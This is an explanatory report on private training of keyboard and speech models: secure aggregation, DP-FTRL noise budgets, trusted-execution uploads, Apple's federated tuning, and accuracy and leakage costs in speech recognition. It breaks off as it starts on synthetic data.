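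To find the order of the words, the researchers had the updated model write sentences using only the recovered words. They kept the sentences that the update had made much more likely. The attack worked on updates from 16 to 256 short text messages. Adding noise on the phone stopped the attack only when there was enough noise to spoil the model.

Suliman and Leith produced the updates themselves, so they did not show that anyone had read Gboard users' messages. Their attack also misses words outside the dictionary, so it would probably miss a surname like "Okafor" but not "doctor" or "Thursday". Still, Google's server received updates of this kind, and Suliman and Leith say Gboard did not use secure aggregation to hide them at the time. Sending only updates from the phone therefore offers little protection against a server that keeps and studies them.

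A company has to hide each phone's update from the server. It also has to limit how much one phone can affect the model, because the finished model can memorise what people typed even when the updates are hidden.

### Two phones with masks that cancel

Secure aggregation deals with the updates. Suppose Alice's phone wants to contribute the number 12 and Bob's phone 30. The two phones first agree on a random number from 0 to 99, say 75, which the server doesn't know. Alice's phone adds this mask and Bob's subtracts it. All the arithmetic wraps around, so that 0 comes after 99:

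Alice's phone sends 12 + 75 = 87

Bob's phone sends 30 − 75 = −45, which becomes 55

The server adds 87 + 55 = 142, which becomes 42

The masks cancel, so 42 is the correct total. Because every mask was equally likely, the server cannot learn anything about Alice's 12 from 87 alone.

With only two phones, Alice could subtract her 12 from the total and learn Bob's number. Real groups are much larger, and each phone shares masks with many others. The phones also round their parameters to whole numbers and use a range wide enough that the true total can't wrap around.

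If Bob's phone loses its connection after Alice's has sent 87, nothing cancels the 75. To handle this, phones use Shamir secret sharing in advance to exchange pieces of the secrets that generate their masks. The remaining phones can then help the server remove a leftover mask. This takes several rounds of messages, and Gascón and Raykova say the need to keep phones online for so long has limited the method's use. Their newer protocol lets a phone send one message and leave, while small committees of other phones help decrypt the total. Google has introduced it for counting, but not for training keyboards.

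In the original design, the work also grew with the square of the number of phones, since every pair needed a mask. A group of 100 phones has 4,950 pairs, and a group of 6,500 has about 21 million. By 2023 Google could use secure aggregation with groups of that size for two Gboard models, one in US English and one in Spanish, but Xu and colleagues found that secure aggregation was notably slower.

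A dishonest server could still learn Alice's update by filling the rest of a round with fake phones. If 6,499 fake phones contribute zeros, the total is her update. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) calls this a continuing major challenge for secure aggregation. Suliman and Leith add that Google also runs the system that verifies the phones' identities. Noise could protect Alice, but in the Gboard system the server adds it after receiving the sum, so it protects her from people who study the finished model but not from Google.

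### Spreading noise over thousands of rounds

A common way to achieve differential privacy in training is to pick participants at random in each round, which makes it uncertain whether a given person took part. Google can't do this reliably with phones because they are available only when their owners charge them.

Gboard instead uses a method called DP-FTRL, short for "differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader". It relies on the fact that the model after any round depends on the sum of all the updates so far. If the server adds fresh noise in every round, the running total after seven rounds contains seven separate pieces of noise. DP-FTRL arranges the rounds in blocks instead. For eight rounds, there is one piece of noise for each single round, each pair, each group of four and all eight. The server can then put together the total for seven rounds from three blocks:

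rounds 1 to 4 + rounds 5 and 6 + round 7

The total now contains three pieces of noise. Each piece has to be larger, because every round belongs to four blocks, and a phone that took part in that round affects all four. Over eight rounds, this outweighs the benefit. Over a thousand, the blocks are clearly better. If one unit of noise per round would give a certain level of protection, the error in the running total after 1,023 rounds is:

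Fresh noise: √1,023 ≈ 32 units

Blocks: √(10 × 11) ≈ 10.5 units

Here the total consists of ten blocks, and each round belongs to eleven blocks. The calculation assumes that each phone takes part once. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024) describes a newer version that replaces the blocks with a more flexible pattern of correlated noise, in which later noise partly cancels earlier noise. The new version needs less memory and works better across different numbers of rounds.

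Google states the privacy budget in zCDP, or zero-concentrated differential privacy, which suits bell-shaped noise. If one phone can change a total by at most C and the noise has a standard deviation of z × C, the budget ρ for that total is:

ρ = 1 / (2z²)

With z = 7, this is about 0.01. The privacy budgets for separate totals add up, but a phone that contributes to the same block twice can change that block's total by 2C, which quadruples the budget used. Google therefore made phones wait between two and six days before taking part again.

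One can convert ρ into the more familiar epsilon for a chosen δ:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

The formula slightly overstates epsilon. For a ρ of 0.89 and a δ of 10⁻¹⁰, it gives 9.9, while the more exact method used by Xu and colleagues gives 9.0. The table shows four of their next-word models, with epsilon calculated from the formula. The last column shows how much more often people picked a suggested word with each model than with the previous model.

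| Language | Estimated phones | zCDP (ρ) | Epsilon at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | Previous model | Change in suggestions picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 million | 1.86 | 15 | Simple word statistics | +4.0% |
| German | 3.24 million | 0.48 | 7.1 | Simple word statistics | +8.3% |
| English (US), with secure aggregation | 15 million | 0.25 | 5.0 | Neural network without privacy noise | −0.3% |
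| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 0.45 | 6.9 | Neural network without privacy noise | +0.2% |

The large gains in Germany and Portugal come from replacing an old kind of model, so they are little help in judging how much privacy protection hurts the models. The American and Brazilian comparisons are better tests, and the noise added for privacy made hardly any difference there. Google also trained the models on public web pages first, which cut about 1,000 rounds of training on users' phones.

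Languages with fewer phones got weaker privacy protection because the same phones have to take part in training again sooner. The Portuguese model had only 0.83 million phones to draw on, and its privacy loss, measured in zCDP, was more than seven times that of the US English model, even though its training lasted only 530 rounds.

*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) dates the first of these formal guarantees to February 2022, for a Spanish language model. Google had been training Gboard models on phones since at least 2018, so it used the method for several years without a formal guarantee. It now requires differential privacy for every new keyboard language model that it trains this way.

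### Apple's tuning of speech settings

Apple developed its system to tune the settings of a speech recogniser, a smaller task than training a neural network. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes how the recogniser adds personal words to its general vocabulary. It takes them from the user's contacts, search history, frequently visited addresses and similar sources. About 30 settings control this process, including how much weight the recogniser gives to contacts the user often calls. Apple wanted to find settings that worked well for everyone without seeing the personal data.

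The phone keeps a sample of its owner's spoken requests. Apple's server sends it several combinations of settings for the speech recogniser, and the phone tests each one on the saved recordings. It reports only how well each combination performed. The server compares results from many phones, chooses a more promising range of settings and repeats the process. This method doesn't require a shared network or a list of millions of changes.

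Measuring performance is difficult because the phone has no correct transcript. Apple used a separate model that estimates how likely each recognised word is to be right:

estimated word error rate = 100 × (1 − average confidence) + correction

The correction allows for words that the recogniser missed. On 3,654 requests that people had transcribed, the estimate was 12.1 percent and the true rate was 12.0 percent. On phones, the estimate was unreliable with 10,000 requests but settled at around 13 percent with 100,000 or more. Paulik and colleagues attributed the remaining difference to recordings of background noise, which they had removed from the transcribed set.

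In requests where personal words affected the final transcript, the word error rate fell from 24.4 to 20.1 percent. These made up only about 4 percent of requests to Siri, but they were hard for the general recogniser. Apple obtained these figures by having people listen to several thousand anonymised recordings sampled from its servers. The phones could find better settings on their own, but Apple still used human review to confirm the improvement.

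Apple also used this method to tune six settings in its news recommendations, including how quickly an article should drop in the ranking. After six rounds, people opened about 2 percent more articles a day.

A few performance scores reveal much less than an update with millions of numbers. But Apple sent the scores without the formal privacy noise it added to model updates, so the privacy of tuning depends on sending very little and removing the user's identity. Apple later extended the system to train shared neural networks for its keyboard and for detecting Siri's wake phrase. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application*, by Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, describes another such network, which identifies the app a user wants.

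### Uploading text that only approved programs can open

Google's newest system trains models on its servers instead of on phones. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how phones send encrypted training data to the servers, where only certain programs can decrypt it. These programs run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor. The processor certifies which software is running there with a signature that can be traced back to the chip maker.

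The system builds on the key service that Cheu and colleagues used to summarise private recordings. It works as follows:

1. The phone obtains an encryption key from the key service, which itself runs in a trusted execution environment. It also receives an access policy containing the complete training program and digital fingerprints of the software that may run it.
2. The phone checks that the key service's software and the policy both appear in a transparency log, a public record that anyone can inspect. This stops Google from showing different policies to different users without anyone noticing.
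3. The phone encrypts its training data, ties the data to the policy and uploads everything. Its work is then done.
4. Once enough uploads have arrived, Google starts the program. The key service gives the decryption keys only to an environment that runs the listed software. That environment checks any other machines before it shares work with them.
5. The program trains the model, limits each phone's influence and adds noise. It releases only the noisy model.
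6. The keys expire and the key service erases them, which makes the uploads unreadable even if copies remain.

Collection and training must both finish before the keys expire. If the keys last 30 days, a company that collects uploads for six days has 24 days left to finish training the model.

The key service records each program's progress to stop Google from repeating the training and averaging out the noise. In an example from Daly and colleagues, a program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes during round 206. It may restart from a backup made after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one, because that would make it release the round 200 model again with different noise.

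### Does the data still stay on the phone?

With the older system, Google's simplest explanation of federated learning was that a user's text never left the phone. That is no longer true for models trained in the new way. Google had already prepared for this change in *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), which defined federated learning by the control people's devices keep over the data and its uses, rather than by where training happens.

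There is a good argument for this change, although it may look like changing the meaning of a promise after making it. Suliman and Leith showed that the old uploads could reveal much of the text anyway. When the old system ran without secure aggregation, Google could open those uploads and had to promise not to study them. Under the new system, Google receives the text itself but should be unable to open it.

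The new arrangement is worse if the protection fails. An attacker who defeats it while the keys are valid could obtain training text from millions of people, whereas one who broke into the old server during a round might have obtained updates from a few thousand phones and would still have had to reconstruct the text. The company should therefore tell users that their typing leaves the phone in encrypted form and that a program they haven't read will process it. "Your data never leaves your device" would be false, and most people would not guess that from the term "federated learning".

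### What Google gained

In the old system, a phone had to be available when the server needed it and stay connected until it had finished training. Daly and colleagues trained a Japanese model this way for 3,000 rounds over 38 days. Of the 35.5 million phones available at some point during that time, only 8.5 million (24 percent) contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished one.

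Both the old and new systems needed 3,000 × 6,500 = 19.5 million contributions. The old system got them from 8.5 million phones, which took part 2.3 times each on average. With the new system, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them, each 1.1 times on average.

Training needs less noise for the same protection when it uses each phone less often. The program also has all the uploads before it starts, so it can space out each phone's contributions as widely as possible. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, the most times any phone took part fell from eight to three, and the shortest gap between a phone's contributions rose from 561 rounds to 1,822. The old system would have needed almost twice as much noise to meet the same privacy budget.

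Google then tested English models on real Gboard users, with 3.5 million phones in each group. The best model from the new system had a zCDP budget of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model already in use. At a δ of 10⁻¹⁰, these correspond to:

New: 0.215 + 2√(0.215 × 23.03) ≈ 4.7

Old: 0.641 + 2√(0.641 × 23.03) ≈ 8.3

People typed just as fast with the new model and changed its suggestions no more often. The groups were so large that even a small loss of quality would probably have shown up, so this is strong evidence that Google could improve privacy without making the keyboard worse. Training also took three weeks instead of two months.

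An epsilon of 4.7 is still a fairly loose guarantee. In the worst case, an attacker who thought there was a 1 percent chance that Alice used a certain phrase could become 98 percent sure under the old budget and 52 percent sure under the new one. Each budget covers only one model, and Alice's phone may contribute to the next one too. It also covers only one device, so a person who types on both a phone and a tablet has less protection.

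### Small models and imperfect chips

The largest model Google has trained in the new system has 10 million parameters. Moving the work to servers should allow much larger models than phones can train, but 10 million is only slightly more than the 6.4 million of the older Gboard models. The language model that sorts Recorder transcripts is about 400 times as large, but Google runs that model on private data without training it on that data. Daly and colleagues say much larger models may need graphics processors inside the protected environment and faster communication between machines. The keyboard results are therefore weak evidence that a company could train a conversational assistant this way.

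The arrangement also depends on the chip makers. Cheu and colleagues assume that the maker and the service provider do not work together. Even an honest maker can produce a faulty chip. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, found that an attacker in control of a server could forge the certificates of the first generation of AMD processors to have the protection that Google uses. A forged certificate could cause a key service to release its keys to the wrong program. Google can refuse uploads to older chips, but newer chips may have faults that researchers haven't found yet.

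Eichner and colleagues (2024) did not consider attacks on the physical hardware because they required "a very high degree of sophistication". Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, drew attention to TEE.fail, a cheap and fairly simple attack that uses a small device placed between a memory chip and the motherboard. It works against current Intel and AMD processors if the attacker also controls the operating system. Intel (2025) replied that its protection still does not cover such attacks. Schneier objects that secure enclaves should guard against exactly this kind of physical access. His objection is especially strong here because the company that runs the service may already own the data centre, while a thief would have to get past its guards.

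An attacker may be able to learn private information without breaking the protection, by using a side-channel attack. This kind of attack studies traces that a program leaves while it runs, such as which parts of memory it uses and when. In *SNPeek*, Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Google, tested a Google program that finds popular items in private data. They found that its memory use depended on the data, so someone who controlled the server could learn more about a person's contribution than the published result revealed. The chip makers treat this kind of leak as the application developer's responsibility. Programs can hide their memory use or add noise to it, but this slows them down. Eichner and colleagues left the problem for later work.

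Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to find more side channels, so their system for counting adds secure aggregation inside the protected hardware. An attacker has to defeat both the hardware's protections and the secure aggregation. Training would benefit from the same combination, but secure aggregation can only add numbers, and Google's new training program works on the decrypted text.

### Who can check what

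Users of the old Gboard system had to take most of its privacy protections on trust. An expert could, with considerable effort, examine the app to see whether it masked its updates, but nobody outside Google could see whether the server added the noise.

Outside experts can now read the training program in the transparency log, check how it adds noise and confirm that it stops when it reaches its privacy budget. They don't need a participating phone to do this. Google can still load some settings and private processing steps while the program runs. The experts can't see these, but they can check that the program limits each person's influence whatever those steps do.

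| What someone might want to check | Google's old system | Google's new system | Apple's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the phone sends | Experts who examine the app | Experts who examine the app | Users, in their privacy settings |
| Which programs use the data | Only Google | Anyone who reads the log; the phone also checks it before uploading | Only Apple |
| Whether the server adds enough noise | Only Google | Anyone who can read the program | Only Apple |
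| Whether old uploads become unreadable | Only Google | Only Google | Only Apple |

Apple lets users see what their phones have shared, which is more useful to most people than a log of computer programs. But Eichner and colleagues note that Apple has not published the code for the phone or the server, so users can't verify what happens to the reports they see.

Outsiders also can't verify that the new system's keys expire on time, because a protected environment has no dependable clock. Cheu and colleagues partly solve this by having phones check the dates on each key. If the server's clock is far behind, new keys will appear to have expired, and if it is far ahead, they will not yet be valid. Phones refuse to upload data in either case. This gives Google a good reason to keep the clock right while it still wants data, but it doesn't prove that expired keys no longer exist.

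The phone is also difficult to check. Google publishes much of the code, but that code is part of larger apps whose own code may be private, and most phones can't certify their software to an outsider as the servers can. The guarantees therefore cover the data only once it enters the encrypted upload, and an auditor needs other evidence that the app doesn't also send the text somewhere else.

### Whose phones take part

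Both Google and Apple wait until a phone is charging and on Wi-Fi or another unmetered connection, so people who rely on mobile data or charge their phones briefly during the day may never contribute. The old Gboard system also favoured phones that were available often or at unpopular times. The new system removes this bias by using all uploads about equally, but it still can't learn from phones that never upload.

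This is the same problem as the lopsided panel, but with much larger groups. Paulik and colleagues suggest testing the finished model on real users to detect this bias. That could work well for keyboards, because the test can include people whose phones never took part in training. Google would have to look at those people's results separately, because an average over 3.5 million phones could hide poor suggestions for a small group.

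Apple's system includes only devices whose owners have opted into data collection, while Google includes eligible Gboard users unless they opt out. The privacy protection makes Google's default less worrying than an opt-out default for human review, but people may still object to a company using their messages to improve its product, even if nobody can read them.

Google has a technical reason to prefer an opt-out, because its privacy guarantee depends on having many participants. If only 4 percent of the 35.5 million available Japanese phones had opted in, each of those 1.4 million phones would have had to contribute about 14 times to complete the same training. Google would then have had to add far more noise, accept a much larger privacy budget or train for fewer rounds.

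## How much accuracy does private training cost in speech recognition?

Formal privacy protection barely reduced the accuracy of Google's keyboard models, but it reduces the accuracy of speech recognisers more. Pelikan, Azam and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, estimated in *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition* (2023) that privacy noise raises the word error rate by 1.3 to 4.6 percentage points. They presented the study at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. The estimate assumes 7 million to 70 million users, but the experiment behind it had fewer than 35,000.

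### Why speech is harder than typing

Speech models are much larger than keyboard models. Apple's experimental speech recogniser had 255 million parameters, while Google's keyboard models trained on phones had at most 6.4 million. The server adds noise to every parameter, so the total size of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters. A model with 40 times as many parameters therefore gets about six times as much total noise, while the limit on the size of each phone's update stays the same.

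Models of this size are also hard to train on phones. In *Federated Learning of Large ASR Models in the Real World*, Xiao, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained a Google recogniser with 130 million parameters on people's smartphones. Training the whole model used 1.34 GB of a phone's memory and produced a 72 MB upload each round, while training only the last part reduced these to 727 MB and 29 MB.

Unlike typed text, speech varies from person to person even when the words are the same. Each phone mostly records one person's voice, so the updates from different phones pull the model in different directions. A voice also identifies the speaker even when the words don't, so a relative could recognise who asked for a kitchen timer.

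The biggest difference between keyboard prediction and speech recognition is that typing always provides the correct label for training. When someone types "late" after "running", "late" is the word the model should have predicted. After a spoken request, the phone has only the audio and the recogniser's own transcript, which may be wrong, and a model trained on its own transcripts learns to repeat the errors in them.

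### Substitutes for a correct transcript

People sometimes supply the correct transcript by fixing a mistake. If someone says "covid", gets "covert" and changes it, the phone has the audio, the error and probably the correct word. But people also edit because they have changed their minds, for example from "see you at six" to "see you at seven". In *The Gift of Feedback*, Zhou, Prabhavalkar and colleagues (2023) found that a Google recogniser's quality quickly collapsed when they trained it on every edited transcript.

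They then used only edits that contained one of 241 recent names and terms, such as "Mbappe", which the old model was likely to get wrong. On test sentences with these words, the word error rate fell from 17.5 to 16.1 percent. The rate for ordinary speech rose from 4.4 to 4.6 percent, but averaging the new model with the old one reversed this rise and kept the improvement on the listed words. A synthetic voice read the test sentences, so the result shows that the model learned new words, but not that it recognizes real voices better. Only about half of the listed words appeared in 300 rounds of training. The model usually stopped making mistakes on a word after at least 100 examples.

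Xiao and colleagues selected the corrections more carefully. Each phone discarded implausible edits such as "covertcovid", and gave each remaining example a weight based on the corrected words in it:

weight of a word = (1 − the old model's accuracy on it) / how often it occurs

A correction's weight is proportional to the old model's error rate on the word divided by the word's frequency. If the old model gets "PyTorch" right 20 percent of the time and "meeting" 95 percent of the time, and "meeting" occurs 100 times as often, a correction to "PyTorch" counts 0.8 / (0.05 / 100) = 1,600 times as much as one to "meeting". With this weighting, the error rate on speech with corrected words fell from 17.5 to 14.9 percent, and the rate on general speech stayed at 4.4 percent. Without selection or weighting, the rate on speech with corrected words fell only to 17.2 percent.

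This method conflicts with differential privacy, which keeps any one phone from counting much more than the others. Xiao and colleagues used differential privacy to count how often words occurred, but do not describe adding noise to the updates.

Corrections also come only from people who bother to make them. Someone whose dictation is mostly wrong may stop using it, and a smart speaker has no keyboard for typing corrections.

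A stronger model can supply transcripts for speech that nobody corrects. The recogniser on a phone has to keep up with live speech, but a larger one could process saved recordings overnight. The smaller model then trains on the larger one's transcripts as if they were correct, so it also learns the larger model's mistakes, which are probably most common for the voices that need the most help. Using only high-confidence transcripts removes many of these mistakes, but it may also remove the unusual voices.

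### What Apple's researchers measured

Pelikan and colleagues avoided the transcript problem by using two public collections of people reading aloud that included correct transcripts. They first trained a model on 100 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks read by 251 people. Then they treated each of the 34,753 English speakers in their Common Voice training set as a separate phone. These speakers had recorded an average of 2.8 minutes each, though one had recorded 84 hours.

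The starting model got 61.2 percent of words wrong on Common Voice. Federated training with 1,024 simulated phones per round reduced this to about 19 percent after 2,000 rounds. Differences between voices made training harder. In a test with 16 phones per round, shuffling the recordings so that each phone held a mixture of voices lowered the error rate from 26.3 to 25.0 percent.

Noise did a lot of damage at first, because some layers of the model change far more than others during training. Suppose a phone's update has a size of 0.10 in one layer and 0.01 in another, and the limit for the whole update is 0.01. A single limit shrinks both layers by the same factor:

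0.10 → 0.00995 and 0.01 → 0.000995

The second layer's contribution is now tiny, but it receives as much noise per parameter as the first. Pelikan and colleagues gave each layer its own limit instead. With two equal limits of 0.01 / √2, each layer's contribution is 0.00707. The squares still add up to 0.01², so the same privacy guarantee requires no extra noise, but the second layer's contribution is seven times as large. The server also adjusts the size of each layer's step, which helps layers with small updates keep learning.

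The table shows word error rates on Common Voice. The last two columns give epsilon at δ = 10⁻⁹, first for the speakers in the experiment and then for a larger population.

| Noise (relative) | One limit | A limit per layer | Epsilon, 34,753 speakers | Projected epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.9% | 19.1% | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| 1 | 26.7% | 19.3% | 1.1 billion | 270 with 70 million users |
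| 3 | 31.1% | 20.4% | 120 million | 7.2 with 70 million users |
| 10 | Not reported | 23.7% | 11 million | 4.5 with 7 million users |
| 20 | Not reported | 26.5% | 2.6 million | 4.5 with 3.5 million users |
| 30 | Not reported | 28.2% | 1.1 million | 6.5 with 1.7 million users |

An epsilon in the millions gives no privacy protection, so the experiment measured only how much noise the model could tolerate. The privacy budgets low enough to be useful are projections.

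Private training had error rates of 20.4 and 23.7 percent. The headline losses of 1.3 and 4.6 points are relative to federated training without noise. A company deciding whether to stop collecting recordings would compare private training with ordinary training on a server, which had an error rate of 17.8 percent, or 15.6 percent when each step used three times as much audio. Private training's error rates are 4.8 and 8.1 points above that 15.6 percent.

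The noise reduces accuracy less when training starts from a better model. When Pelikan and colleagues started from a model trained on all 960 hours of LibriSpeech, the error rate was 16.8 percent without noise, 17.8 percent at noise level 3 and 19.7 percent at level 10. This starting point is closer to that of a company that already has a good recogniser.

The results for French and German were similar, using starting models trained on about 50 hours of speech in the same language. The French error rate rose from 15.2 to 16.0 percent at a projected epsilon of 5.5, and the German rate rose from 11.0 to 12.0 percent at 5.4. Both projections assume more than 46 million users. Separate limits for each layer hardly helped in these languages, because the layers' updates were more similar in size.

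### From thousands of speakers to millions

The same noise protects people better in a larger group because each person has less influence on the average. If the limit is C and S phones take part in a round, one phone can change the average by at most C / S. Pelikan and colleagues write the noise on the average as σ × C, so the ratio of the noise to one phone's largest effect is:

z = (σ × C) / (C / S) = σ × S

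Noise level 10 in the table corresponds to a σ of 0.00001:

In the experiment: z = 0.00001 × 1,024 ≈ 0.01

In the projection: z = 0.00001 × 204,800 ≈ 2

In the experiment, one phone could change the average by about 100 times as much as the noise did, so the noise did not hide any phone's contribution. With 204,800 phones a round, one phone's largest effect would be half the size of the noise. Pelikan and colleagues expect a similar error rate because the model receives the same noise in both cases.

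A larger population also lets each phone take part less often. If a company picks 204,800 phones from 7 million each round, each phone takes part about 59 times in 2,000 rounds. With 70 million phones, this falls to about six times, and the projected epsilon for noise level 10 falls from 4.5 to 0.75.

Nobody ran the training at this scale, because simulating so many phones would have taken too much computing. The error rate might be lower than projected, since larger rounds also use more speech. Without added noise, going from 8 to 256 phones a round cut the error rate from 28.8 to 18.9 percent. It could also be higher, because real phones record mumbled requests in noisy kitchens and have no correct transcripts. The calculation also assumes that the company can pick phones at random, which Google could not do reliably for its keyboard, but Pelikan and colleagues expect other methods to need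 only somewhat more users.

Training for 2,000 rounds with 204,800 phones in each also requires about 410 million contributions, 21 times as many as Google's Japanese keyboard model needed. Without compression, each phone would have to download about a gigabyte every time it took part.

### Speech models with a language model inside

Newer recognisers often combine an encoder, which turns sound into numbers, with a language model, which turns those numbers into text. Luque, López and Sant (2026) found in *Component-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Multilingual Speech-LLMs* that Apple's method can fail on such models. They simulated 316 phones, each with one audiobook reader in one of eight languages, and trained small add-on modules instead of the whole model.

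In a model that combined OpenAI's Whisper encoder with the language model TinyLlama, the encoder had 73 percent of the trainable parameters. Limits based on the size of each layer therefore gave it most of the allowance. But the language model's updates were about ten times as large, so these limits cut away most of what it needed to learn. Luque and colleagues gave the two parts separate limits:

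encoder: C × √0.05 ≈ 0.22 C

language model: C × √0.95 ≈ 0.97 C

The squares again add up to C², so the overall guarantee doesn't change. The table shows word error rates when both parts were trainable. Adaptive limits follow the size of recent updates.

| Model | No privacy | One limit | Limits by layer size | Adaptive limits | Separate encoder limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper + TinyLlama | 18.4% | 19.6% | 30.5% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
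| Whisper + EuroLLM | 17.6% | 14.6% | 19.8% | 18.5% | 16.0% |
| Voxtral | 13.6% | 14.7% | Not reported | 14.1% | 15.0% |

The separate encoder limit prevented the collapse, but a single limit for everything did slightly better on all three models. Luque and colleagues argue that their version protects voices better because the encoder gets 4.5 times as much noise relative to its limit, but they did not test this with an attack.

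Privacy appears to improve the EuroLLM model only because the version without privacy trained badly. Training the encoder more slowly gave that version an error rate of 12.6 percent and the best private version 14.4 percent, a difference of 1.8 points. Leaving the encoder unchanged worked even better with both Whisper models. With the encoder unchanged, the best private EuroLLM model had an error rate of 13.6 percent, only 0.3 points above the version without privacy, and the phones did not have to send encoder updates.

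Even with these accuracy losses, the privacy protection was very weak. Luque and colleagues give no epsilon, but they used a noise multiplier (z) of 0.1. By the zCDP formula used for the keyboard models, a single round has a ρ of 50, which gives an epsilon of about 118 at a δ of 10⁻¹⁰. Picking phones at random barely improves this, and each phone took part in about twelve rounds, which weakens the protection further.

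### What an update reveals about the speaker

Someone who sees a single phone's update may learn about the speaker without recovering any of their words. Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues (2025), in *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models*, tested whether a server's operator could do this. They trained copies of a speech model on single recordings from people whose traits they knew, and summarised the resulting parameters. To guess a new person's trait, they checked which group's average that person's update most resembled. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

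| Trait | Wav2Vec2 | HuBERT | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–24 or 35–44 | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| Native or non-native accent | 100% | 80% | 93% |
| Speech disorder or none | 59% | 76% | 81% |
| Calm or angry | 52% | 67% | 83% |
| Happy or sad | 50% | 54% | 75% |
| Calm or fearful | 46% | 48% | 73% |
| Male or female | 64% | 63% | 46% |

Age and accent leaked almost completely, at 30 to 50 points above chance. All three models leaked speech disorders, by 9 to 31 points, although the result for Wav2Vec2 is close to chance. Only Whisper clearly leaked emotions. Sex leaked least, which is surprising because it is one of the easiest things to hear in a voice.

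Al-Ali and colleagues suggest that a model changes most when it trains on speech unlike what it has already trained on. Their models had trained on many men and women but few foreign accents. To test this explanation, they gave Wav2Vec2 extra training on 137 recordings covering ten accents. The attack's accuracy at picking the right accent out of the ten fell from at least 90 percent to no more than 20 percent for any accent. The attack could still identify five accents that were missing from the extra training, including Japanese and Polish.

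The explanation fits accents well but other traits less well. Whisper was trained on far more varied audio than the other two models, yet it leaked the most information about emotions and speech disorders.

The test conditions favoured an attacker. Each update came from one recording, everyone in the age and accent tests read the same text, the age test used only 70 men, and the emotions were performed by 24 actors. Secure aggregation would hide individual updates from the server, and enough noise should hide them too, but Al-Ali and colleagues tested neither defence. The results still suggest that unprotected updates reveal the most about people whose speech the model has not yet learned.

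### Who loses the most accuracy

Federated training can make speech recognition less accurate for people with unusual speech, even when no noise is added during training. *Regularized Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Dysarthric and Elderly Speech Recognition* (Zhong, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared it with ordinary training for 16 people with dysarthria, a disorder that makes speech slurred or hard to control. In *Towards Personalized Federated Learning for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026), the same group tried to reduce the loss of accuracy by giving each speaker a partly personal model. The table shows word error rates grouped by how easily listeners can understand the speaker.

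| How understandable | Ordinary training | Federated | Federated, partly personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 64.0% | 72.4% | 69.0% |
| Low | 34.9% | 38.8% | 37.3% |
| Medium | 21.4% | 22.8% | 21.2% |
| High | 6.1% | 6.7% | 6.2% |

Accuracy fell by 8.4 points for the speakers who were hardest to understand and by 0.7 points for those who were easiest. Relative to their original error rates, the losses were more even, between 7 and 13 percent. But eight more errors per hundred words matter more to someone who already has trouble using the service.

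The 2025 study also used interviews with older people recorded for Alzheimer's research. In the final test, federated training raised the error rate from 22.9 to 25.4 percent for the older people and from 15.9 to 16.8 percent for their interviewers. Sending updates after every small batch of speech almost closed the gap with ordinary training, but training took about nine times as long. With privacy noise, each extra update would also use up some of the privacy budget.

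The partly personal models create a different privacy problem. The server decides whose updates to combine by comparing speakers' individual updates or averages calculated from their speech. Secure aggregation hides this kind of information, and Al-Ali and colleagues used individual updates to guess people's traits.

Limits and noise would probably add to the unequal losses. If unfamiliar speech produces larger updates, a limit removes more from the people whose speech the model most needs to learn. Noise also makes it harder to learn from small groups. Suppose 0.2 percent of the phones in a round belong to people with a certain accent. Since each phone's update has the same limit, this group's combined effect on the average can be at most 1/500 of the maximum effect of all the phones together. The same amount of noise can therefore hide the changes this group needs while barely affecting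 the changes everyone needs. Pelikan and colleagues report averages over all test speakers, which could conceal such a loss.

Small languages face the same problem because their speakers have fewer phones in total. For about 350,000 users, the Apple projection gives an epsilon of 13 at a noise level of 100, with an error rate of 33.9 percent instead of 19.1 percent. The recogniser would be poor and the privacy protection fairly weak. Recordings from paid volunteers would probably help these speakers more.

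### What companies have done on real phones

The two Google studies are the closest to real use, since Zhou and colleagues also trained on users' devices. Both report error rates on test sets, not results from people who used the new recogniser. Xiao and colleagues used only 128 phones per round, so the noise needed for a meaningful guarantee would probably have drowned out the updates.

Apple has used federated learning to tune Siri's speech settings, a much smaller task than training a full recogniser. Google's newer system trains on encrypted uploads, so the training would not have to run on phones. However, the largest model Google has trained this way is one-thirteenth the size of the recogniser in Xiao and colleagues' study.

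## Can artificial data stand in for what users say and type?

Synthetic data is text or speech that a model generates to resemble what users produce. Because software generates synthetic speech from text, the speech always comes with a correct transcript to train on, which a spoken request recorded on a phone lacks. A company can generate as much synthetic data as its computing power allows. The main difficulty is making the data similar enough to real use.

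### Three ways to make it

The simplest method uses only public sources. Engineers have a language model write messages like those people send from their phones, or have a synthetic voice read sentences aloud. The company collects no data from its users, so it has to guess what they say and type.

With voting, the company generates many candidate texts, and users' devices pick the ones most similar to the text stored on them. The devices or the server add noise to the votes, so the company learns what is popular but not what text any one person has.

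A company can also train the generator itself on user data, using the clipping and noise of differential privacy, and then have it write new examples. The privacy guarantee covers everything the generator writes, so the company can reuse the output without drawing further on the privacy budget. *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant that skips this training. It puts real examples in a model's prompt and applies differential privacy to the model's choice of each next word. Words that the model could have predicted without the private examples use none of the privacy budget. Whoever runs this method still has to process the real examples, so the method protects people from readers of the output but not from the company.

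### How phones vote on Apple's invented emails

Counting works for short Genmoji prompts but not for whole emails, so Apple described a voting method for emails in 2025:

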